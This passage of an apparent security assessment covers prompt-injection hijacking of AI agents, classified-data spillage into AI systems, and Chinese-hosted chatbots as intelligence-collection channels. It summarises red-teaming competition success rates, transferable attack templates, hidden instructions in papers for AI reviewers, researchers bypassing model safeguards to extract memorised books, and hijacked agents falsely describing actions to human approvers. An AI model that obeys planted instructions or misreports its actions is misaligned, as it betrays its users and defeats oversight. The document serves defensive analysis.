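Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the contestants saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A foreign intelligence service would have to guess at both. But the rates also include amateurs' failed experiments, while a professional could practise elsewhere and use only what worked. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5 and about half worked against the weakest models.

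The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Because attacks can transfer between models, agencies get less protection from buying from several vendors, since one well-made page could hijack agents from more than one of them. Using a second company's model to check the first is also less reliable if both read the same page.

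CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that tests must keep changing as attackers change their methods. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found much the same weakness, with more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeding.

### Hijacking rates of newer models

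Models have improved a good deal since the competition, though the published figures come from different tests and only some are comparable.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing code in a restricted setting | None in 200 attempts |
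| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | None in 129 scenarios |
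| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's own test | About 2.9% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder. On the later Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were close behind Opus 5, at 2.6% and 2.8%. In September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside hijacking benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade released since then.

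According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross, GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of attacks that use instructions in outside material. At the lower rate, about one in 35 attacks succeeds.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but does not prove that attacks will always fail. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly produce no successes. They probably were not, because a determined attacker would design something new for this model, as CAISI did in 2024. The results for Opus 4.6 also show that a model can be very safe in one job and quite unsafe in another, so an agency has to test the agent it will use, with its real tools. In November, *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every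 provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tests use long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, that resemble real work more closely than a single email does.

### What six cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA co-wrote the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers many risks besides hijacking, but much of its advice would limit the harm a hijacked agent can do.

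Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and systems should refuse any agent not on a trusted register. If ten agents share one account, investigators cannot tell which one sent the notes, and shutting off the hijacked agent also shuts off the other nine.

Each agent should also have only the permissions its task requires. The agencies give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The guidance suggests splitting work between agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator".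 The shipping agency could let one agent read foreign pages and another send messages, with strict checks on what passes between them.

People should approve important steps before the agent takes them. This works only if they see the real action, including the recipient and the attachment, because a hijacked agent may describe it falsely, as the competition showed. People will also stop reading requests carefully if they have to approve two hundred a day.

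The agencies also list filters that look for hidden instructions, but say that controls on input only partly reduce the risk. Dziemian and colleagues likewise want defences outside the model to keep untrusted text from determining what the agent does next. For example, ordinary software could fix the list of permitted actions before the agent opens the first page. If sending email were not on the list, a page could not make the agent do it, but the page could still distort the agent's summary.

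The strictest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The same document says agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Policy soon moved further from it. On 19 May, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood complained in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that worries about poisoning and hijacking were slowing agencies down, although they called the worries legitimate and proposed security standards to address them. On 5 June, NSPM-11 ordered faster adoption of AI. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, while again listing prompt injection among the risks of agents.

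### Are classified networks safe?

An official might object that the most important systems run on closed networks. Such a network would mostly stop stolen notes from getting out, for the same reason that a planted download command would fail there. It is less certain to stop a stranger's web page from reaching the agent.

Intelligence work requires reading what adversaries write, and classified reports draw on intercepted messages and foreign sources. A Chinese official who suspects that the Americans are reading an email account can put instructions for an AI agent in one of its emails. The network's defences will not block the email, because the agency collected it on purpose.

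On a closed network, then, the main danger is that a hijacked agent would distort information rather than leak it. It could leave out a message, mistranslate a date or give an important report a low priority. The adversary would not know which model the agency uses or whether the attack had worked. It would also risk revealing that it knew about the surveillance, because an analyst might find the instruction.

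### How likely is it?

An attacker can easily reach agents on unclassified systems, where anyone can publish a page or send an email. Classified systems are harder to reach because the attacker has to write something the agency will collect. The evidence that hidden instructions can hijack an agent is stronger than the evidence for poisoning a large model, because contestants in a big public test hijacked every leading model. But the newest models resist most attacks, and an attacker seldom sees the agent's instructions or tools.

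To detect the attack, someone has to compare what the agent read with what it did. Agents keep logs of their actions, but these are long, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can check them effectively. How much damage the attack can do depends on what the agent is permitted to do, which is the only factor the agency fully controls.

People have used hidden instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. No government or security company appears to have publicly accused China of hijacking a US government AI agent. Chinese state hackers already send deceptive emails to American organisations, and they could add a paragraph of instructions for the recipient's AI agent with almost no extra effort.

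China is likely (perhaps a 65% chance) to try using hidden instructions against AI agents at a US agency or defence contractor in the next year. Such attacks are very unlikely (perhaps 10%) to seriously harm US national security. Confidence in both judgements is low, because agencies publish little about what their agents may do, and an attack that makes an agent leave something out might never be discovered. The second estimate should rise if agencies let agents that read outside text send messages or change records without human approval, even if the attacks don't improve.

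## Spillage: secrets that end up in the wrong AI system

Spillage happens when an agency's own staff or software put a secret where it does not belong, so it needs no adversary, unlike hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. The Committee on National Security Systems defines it as a security incident that moves classified information onto a system "not authorized to store or process that information", according to NIST's glossary entry *spillage*. An earlier definition, quoted in The IT Law Wiki's *Spillage*, also covered controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. The earlier definition suits AI better, since most government chatbots handle unclassified work.

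Spillage is mostly accidental, unlike a leak, in which someone deliberately gives a secret to a person who should not have it, or a breach, in which an intruder takes it. Spillage can happen without anyone moving a file. C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* describes cases in which officials classified information that a contractor already held. Spillage can also lead to a breach, for example if an analyst pastes a classified report into a chatbot and a hacker later steals it from the chatbot's provider.

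The committee's rules for responding to spillage also apply to commercial and private systems, according to The IT Law Wiki's *National Instruction On Classified Information Spillage*, so they cover a chatbot company's servers. The White House included spillage in NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response, but the rest of the published text never mentions incident response, so any detailed duties are presumably in the classified annex or in later guidance.

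### Text pasted into an unapproved service

In the best-known case, Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None were classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off security alerts and a review at the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

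CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, which the department barred for most employees, and that his use was "short-term and limited", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA said he last used it in mid-July 2025. Both accounts can be true, because permission to use ChatGPT would not have allowed him to put any document into it.

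In a letter to CISA, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked for a list of the documents and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Removal may have been complicated because, in mid-2025, a court order in a copyright case brought by the New York Times required OpenAI to keep conversations that ordinary users had deleted.

Staff have a strong reason to use outside tools. An anonymous US official who pays for Claude said that 20 minutes at home achieves as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official did not say they had taken government text home, but others in the same position might. This is a security argument for faster AI adoption under NSPM-11, since people with a good approved tool have less reason to use an unapproved one.

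### Training on classified data

The Pentagon plans to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. This goes further than the May 2026 agreements, which only put models on networks that hold secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026). Training a model on a secret document changes its weights, while having it read the document on such a network does not.

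Such training is not spillage as long as the weights stay on an approved system and only people cleared for the data use them. But intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and each analyst sees only what the job requires. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, as saying that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant is trained on all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who works on Iraq could ask the assistant for the names of agents in Asia. Raymond's company sells an alternative to such training, but his objection is sound.

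*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they may see every document in its fine-tuning data. This rule is safe but restrictive. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on data from ten compartments and each analyst has an 80% chance of being cleared for any one of them. If those chances are independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of analysts could use the model. Real clearances overlap more than that, so the true share would be higher, but many analysts would still be excluded.

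NSPM-11 makes the problem more pressing because it gave defence and intelligence leaders until 3 October to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (separate secure networks). When a model moves between enclaves, anything it has memorised moves with it, even if the original documents stay behind.

### How models come to repeat their training text

In training, a model mostly learns general patterns, such as how a shipping report is laid out. But no pattern predicts a particular phone number, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing it, which is called memorisation. Getting the model to output the stored text is called extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. A failed attempt at extraction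 therefore does not prove that the text is absent.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that memorisation rises with a model's size and with how often a passage appears in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce training text, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters.

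The amounts are now much larger. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025 on thirteen books. They supplied a few opening words, asked the model to continue, and kept asking. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
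|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less of the text, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained.

A spilled document is much harder to extract than Harry Potter, which appears online in many copies. A report that one official pasted into a chatbot might appear in the training data once, if at all. Ahmed and colleagues also knew how each book began and could check the model's output against the book. A Chinese intelligence officer could guess the standard opening of an official memo, but would have no copy of the memo to check the rest against.

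Researchers also usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because a shorter one may be a coincidence. Cooper criticises a widely cited study for counting matches of only five words when it reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 90% of a book. A spy might need only two or three words, such as an agent's real name, but would then have no way to tell whether the model had memorised the name or invented it.

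Fine-tuning a model on sensitive records is riskier than including one stray document in a huge training collection. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached an invented identifier to each of a set of medical cases and trained models to give the patient's diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis using only the identifier, which a model could answer reliably only from memory. For an intelligence agency, the equivalent would be a code name and the identity of the person behind it.

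To measure memorisation, they split the data in half and trained one model on each half. In an invented example, the model trained on a record gives the record's secret word a probability of 0.2, and the other model gives it 0.001. The advantage is then ln(0.2 ÷ 0.001), or about 5.3. Anything both models could learn from general patterns cancels out.

Memorisation was worse with small datasets and fast learning rates, and it kept growing long after the models had stopped improving on new cases. Stopping training early helped, but it helped least with rare details that are hard to predict, and classified files contain many of those. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then penalised a model whenever its advantage on a word grew too large. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. It is the most promising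 defence here, although an agency would want to see it work on a much larger model before relying on it to protect agents' names.

### Why nobody can simply delete a document from the weights

An administrator can erase a file because it is stored in a known place on a disk. Training a model on a document slightly changes a vast number of the model's weights, and training on other documents changes the same weights, so there is no single place to erase.

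The reliable remedy is to retrain without the document, starting from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on it. If the document was in a fine-tuning set, this may be quite cheap, because the agency still has the base model. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work.

"Unlearning" is the cheaper alternative. The developer trains the finished model a little more, to suppress certain information and leave the rest intact. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by making models unlearn a set of facts, retraining them on some of those facts, and checking whether the others came back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that more than 88% of the supposedly lost knowledge returned. The retraining hadn't included those other facts, so the models must still have held them.

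Simply rephrasing a question or translating it into another language may also be enough to recover lost information, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). Storing the weights at lower precision can bring it back too, and *KUDA* (2026) concludes that existing unlearning methods tend to "obscure knowledge rather than remove it". *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a good score can create a "false sense of security" because standard tests use only straightforward questions. A newer method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than its predecessors but still falls short of retraining.

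Unlearning still has some value, though. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small models people's email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they gave fewer of the addresses. Fine-tuning the models on their own guesses raised the share recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison it rose from 42% to 63%, while a matched model that had never seen the addresses showed no gain. But the attack was much weaker after deliberate unlearning, and also when the answers were random, as good code names are, instead of following a pattern.

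Relearning requires the model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model. An outsider would therefore have to steal a model on a classified network before making it relearn a secret. An agency should still treat any model that has learned a secret as classified, whatever its unlearning score, until the agency has retrained it without the secret.

### Document lookup that ignores who may see what

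Because of these problems, many agencies store secrets in a library that the assistant searches, rather than in the model's weights. German describes systems where an Iraq analyst's assistant can search only a library on Iraq. If a document is in the wrong library, someone can delete it.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) explains the weakness in the search, which finds passages relevant to a question without checking whether the user is allowed to see them. If the shipping agency kept everything in one library, a question about a port might retrieve a passage from a secret agent working there.

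Many systems fetch the passages closest to a query first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test by Namboothiri in which this still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Restricting the search to permitted documents from the start is safer. The system should also check the permissions of everyone in a conversation, because analysts sharing a chat may not all be allowed to see the same answer.

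These checks rely on accurate labels. Even a perfect permission check will release a secret report that is labeled unclassified, as *Context Kubernetes* (2026) acknowledges. The index is also sensitive because it stores each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an attacker can recover the approximate text from those numbers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Keeping the index on a less secure server is therefore a spill, even if the documents themselves are locked up.

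### What agents keep

An agent that reads a secret report may copy parts of it into its notes, its long-term memory and the logs of its actions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls the result "secondary leakage" and describes cases in which the user sees nothing wrong, but administrators or outside companies can read the secret in logs, monitoring systems or temporary storage.

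Separating users' memories does not fully solve this. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), researchers used an agent's outside tools to extract up to 80% of its stored records even though memories were separated, and 47% when their opportunities were more tightly limited. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) treats memory as one case of a broader problem, in which private text can leak whenever a system puts it into a model's input.

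Some secure systems delete questions and answers at the end of each session. This limits spillage but destroys the logs that investigators need to detect a hijacked agent. It is probably better to keep the logs and protect them as strictly as the most secret document the agent has read.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

A warship's fuel order, a port's tugboat bookings and a list of cancelled dental appointments may each be harmless, but together they could show when the ship will sail. Security officials call this the problem of compilation, and Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets them classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret.

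People who review documents one at a time can easily miss such combinations. A thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs, and the warship example takes three documents. An AI assistant combines documents as part of its normal work, so it might write a secret into a routine summary on an unclassified system. Permission checks would not stop this, because the analyst was allowed to see every source. Investigators would also find no misplaced document to remove.

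The Pentagon plans to test AI for classifying information. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME to start within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have made until now.

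In an August notice, the Air Force admitted that the existing process has high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce these mistakes and help allies get information sooner. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that adversaries might get released material through allies with weaker security or piece together secrets from declassified fragments.

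If a system labeled just one page in a thousand too low, it would expose 140,000 pages of that backlog. Human reviewers might do worse, but their mistakes vary. A single model may repeat the same mistake across the whole department, and every assistant that relies on its labels would then show documents to people who shouldn't see them.

### Can China reach what was spilled?

Spillage helps China only if China can access the system where the secret ended up. Reports of spillage often leave this out and treat a misplaced document as compromised.

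| Where the secret lands | What China would need |
|---|---|
| An American provider's servers | An intrusion, a recruited employee or the user's password |
| The weights of a public model | A customer account, if the model memorised the text and someone can extract it |
| A classified model or library | A recruited user, or a way into the classified network |
| Logs held by a contractor | An intrusion at the contractor |

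The CISA documents went to OpenAI, an American company, and there is no public evidence that anyone in China saw them. A hacker would have to break into OpenAI's systems and then find the documents among the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, although searching for official markings would make that easier. China would not face most of these obstacles if the documents were uploaded to a service hosted there.

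China recruits insiders, who can reach classified systems that outsiders can't. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of spying for a Chinese intelligence officer. Compartments limit what one such recruit can take, but a model trained across compartments, or one that draws on a mislabeled document library, could give a junior clerk answers from files the clerk isn't allowed to open. Spillage inside a secure network could therefore be more dangerous than a careless upload to ChatGPT.

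### Assessment by the four links

The *access* link is usually the hardest for China. Chinese hackers have broken into American telephone companies and federal networks, but no government has publicly said that the hackers collected secrets spilled into an American AI system. The *mechanism* is simple if the secret is in a chat history or a log, because a thief can read it directly. Extracting secrets from a model's weights works in experiments but would be unreliable for a document that appeared only once in its training data.

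A spilled secret *survives* only if it remains useful after the agency discovers the mistake. The agency can change a password in minutes, and a sailing date expires on its own, but an exposed agent's past can't be changed. The *effect* also depends on the kind of secret. Most spilled text is probably routine, and a draft contract would seldom do serious harm.

US government staff or contractors will almost certainly (perhaps 98%) put restricted information into an unapproved AI service in the next year. Confidence is high because the head of a security agency reportedly uploaded restricted files despite his department's controls. China is very unlikely (perhaps 7%) to cause serious harm in that time with secrets spilled into American-run AI systems. Confidence here is low because agencies seldom publish spillage reports and a thief who only reads a chat log may leave little trace. The risk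 would grow considerably if the Pentagon trained one model on data from many compartments and gave it to people cleared for only a few.

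## Chinese-hosted AI services as a means of intelligence collection

A document pasted into a chatbot hosted in China goes to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, so Chinese spies do not have to break into its systems to read the document, as they would with ChatGPT. This is the main reason the Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. There is good evidence that the data go to China, but very little public evidence that Chinese intelligence has used them.

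### What the provider can see

A collection surface is any point where using a product exposes information that a foreign intelligence service could gather. A hosted chatbot, such as one a Navy logistics officer might use on a phone, has several.

| What the officer exposes | Example | What a spy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A request to reword an order for fuel | What the officer is working on |
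| Uploaded files | A spreadsheet of spare parts, with authors' names in its properties | Which equipment is failing, and who else works on it |
| Account details | An email address and phone number | Who the officer is |
| Device fingerprint | Phone model, software version, language | Which other accounts belong to the same person |
| Patterns of use | Forty questions at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | When the office is unusually busy |

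The provider of a hosted AI service must be able to read users' prompts for its model to answer them. Encryption between a user's phone and the server protects the data from outsiders but not from the company that runs the server. Coding tools can expose more than chatbots, since they may upload whole files of code to answer a question about one line.

A device fingerprint is a set of details that together single out one device. Suppose, using invented figures, that one phone in 50 is a certain model, one in 10 runs a certain version of its software, one in 20 has a certain combination of language and time zone, and one in 100 has a certain amount of free storage. If these traits are independent, one phone in a million (50 × 10 × 20 × 100) has all four. An app with 50 million users would have about 50 such phones, and their network addresses would usually distinguish them. An officer who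 signs up under a false name may therefore still be identifiable.

Patterns of use can matter even when the content is worthless. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes, and two months later people noticed that soldiers' jogging routes revealed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

The argument that Chinese-hosted services are a means of espionage has four premises:

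1. The data reach servers in China.
2. The Chinese state can get them from the company.
3. It would choose to do so.
4. The data are worth having.

### Where the data go

DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. In early 2025 the policy also listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data the company collected. These can help identify users because people type in slightly different ways.

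In February 2025, NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, and it encrypted other data with an outdated method and a key written into the app. Someone on the same network, such as a hotel's, could have read or altered the unencrypted data. NowSecure also traced traffic to a cloud service run by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The encryption flaws look like careless engineering, and the Chinese authorities could get the data more easily through the servers than by exploiting those flaws.

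In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Until then, any country's spies could have read those chats, so the exposure was a risk even to users who trusted the Chinese government.

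The best evidence comes from South Korea's privacy regulator, because it had legal powers and DeepSeek answered its questions. In April 2025 it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. One of these companies, the ByteDance affiliate Volcano Engine, received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's design, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The regulator told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed. The findings show that prompts reached a second company that users had no reason to expect, but they don't involve a Chinese intelligence agency.

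The House of Representatives' committee on China went further in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report from the same month. It stated as fact that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, although that route had only been shown to be possible. The claim goes back to Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that found code linked to China Mobile in DeepSeek's web login page. The Associated Press, which first reported the discovery, said that researchers saw no data going to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but could not rule it out for other users.

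So the first premise holds for DeepSeek's app and website, whatever the truth about China Mobile. It does not hold when an American company runs a copy of DeepSeek's model on its own machines. But it can hold for an American product that sends its users' questions to a Chinese company's servers, which the users may never know.

### What Chinese law allows

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Another article lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. American officials often treat the law as proof that every Chinese company is an arm of the intelligence services.

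Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. In 2018, lawyers for the telecommunications company Huawei told US regulators that Chinese law does not let the state force equipment makers to plant backdoors or spyware. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the law's wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and that Chinese courts offer companies little protection against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks that foreign critics read too much into Article 7, but that this hardly matters because the authorities have many other ways to get what they want.

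Most of this dispute concerns hard cases, such as ordering a company to sabotage equipment it sells abroad, but chat logs on a server in China are an easy case. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers them more directly than the law usually quoted. It requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, once the agency has gone through an approval procedure.

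Chinese companies sometimes resist officials. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But they were protecting a valuable business from a financial regulator. A startup would have much less to protect, and would take a far greater risk, if it refused to give the Ministry of State Security a list of American users.

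China's foreign ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. That may well be true, but it doesn't protect American users, because Chinese law allows the government to demand their data. The United States has comparable powers. In 2008 Congress allowed US agencies to compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, under the supervision of a special court. Chinese officials therefore have much the same reason to avoid ChatGPT as American officials have to avoid DeepSeek, though an American company has a better chance of fighting a demand in court.

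### Would China use the data?

China has worked hard to collect data about Americans in bulk. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. US officials blamed China. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the People's Liberation Army with stealing the personal data of about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Chinese intelligence services are therefore unlikely to ignore similar data held by an AI company in Hangzhou.

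There is little direct evidence that China collects intelligence through Chinese-hosted AI services. A senior US official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with the state's surveillance apparatus. The official gave no evidence that outsiders could check. There seems to be no public indictment, defector's account or leaked document showing that Chinese intelligence has used an American's conversations with a chatbot.

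The US Supreme Court faced the same gap in January 2025, when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. The justices accepted that China might take American users' data from the company even if it had not done so yet. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to take a precaution, but an intelligence assessor needs to separate it from the question of what China has done. Here, the third premise is inferred from motive and past conduct.

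### What the text is worth

An intelligence service can now use a language model to find useful information in what people type into chatbots. Most prompts would be of no interest to it, and until recently that gave users some protection, because people would have had to read them all. If 10,000 federal employees each sent five 500-token prompts on each of 250 working days a year, they would produce 12.5 million prompts, or 6.25 billion tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the price RAND gave for running a leading model in 2024, having a model read them all would cost about $31,000. Finding the government employees among other users would take more work, but email addresses, network addresses and the prompts themselves would help.

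An American example shows how much a provider can learn from its users' requests. In October 2025, OpenAI described accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had disclosed a Chinese surveillance project to the company by asking ChatGPT for help with a proposal. The proposed system would track the travel of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, and other people the authorities considered high-risk.

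Users' private questions may be more valuable to Chinese intelligence than their official ones. People ask chatbots about debts, divorces, drinking and trouble at work, and intelligence officers look for these problems when they choose whom to recruit. A government employee who would never put a classified report into DeepSeek might tell it about a gambling problem. In 2015, spies had to steal background-check files to learn such things about government employees. Chatbot logs could add more recent details in the employees' own words.

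### The Homeland Security order

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued an order against DeepSeek, and his department published it in the Federal Register on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, federal civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems "immediately" or ask for an exception.

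The legal basis for a ban is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers supply chain risk, which the government's regulations define as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, plant unwanted functions in it or extract data through it, in order to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information it handles. Under eCFR's *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021), a council of agencies, including the NSA, the FBI and NIST, evaluates a supplier. If the council recommends a ban, it has to explain why milder measures would not be enough and notify the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The homeland security secretary, the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence then each decide whether to issue an order for the systems they are responsible for.

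The council may consider the laws of the supplier's home country and any transfer of data abroad, but it cannot base an order on foreign ownership alone. Homeland Security therefore needed reasons beyond DeepSeek's nationality. According to Bot Mutiny, it gave these:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives government cyber and intelligence bodies "extensive authority" to get into private companies' infrastructure.
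- Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and DeepSeek may also track users and fingerprint their devices.
- Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China, which "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities, and its models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

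All but the last of these concern intelligence collection. The remark about malware in the models would apply equally to a model hosted in the United States.

#### Products built on DeepSeek

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This stops an agency from removing DeepSeek's app but keeping an American app that sends the same questions to DeepSeek's servers. But the wording also appears to include products that run DeepSeek's model entirely on American machines. Read literally, it might even cover ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, which nobody could detect by inspecting the finished program. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that such third-party products will be hard to track.

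Much of the work falls to contractors. Under the regulations, an order can bind suppliers and subcontractors at every tier and cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must watch for new orders and make a reasonable inquiry into what they use, according to Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG*. DHS's contract rules now put the duty to obey such orders in the same part as the federal ban on TikTok. A contractor can ask its software suppliers whether they use DeepSeek, but those suppliers may have to ask their own suppliers, and some will not know.

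#### Exceptions and exclusions

An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order, and CISA decides whether to grant it. The agency needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its mission, and should describe how else it will reduce the risk. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice leaves unclear whether the 60 days run from 24 July. If they do, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor that first read it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to seek an exception.

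Until they have removed DeepSeek, agencies "are encouraged" but not required to monitor traffic in and out of their networks and to add controls to keep data from leaving.

*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. This includes federal employees on their own phones, who could still tell DeepSeek about a gambling problem, for example. The order also leaves out the other five Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September, so it would not stop an agency from buying a service from Moonshot or Alibaba.

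### Defence and intelligence systems

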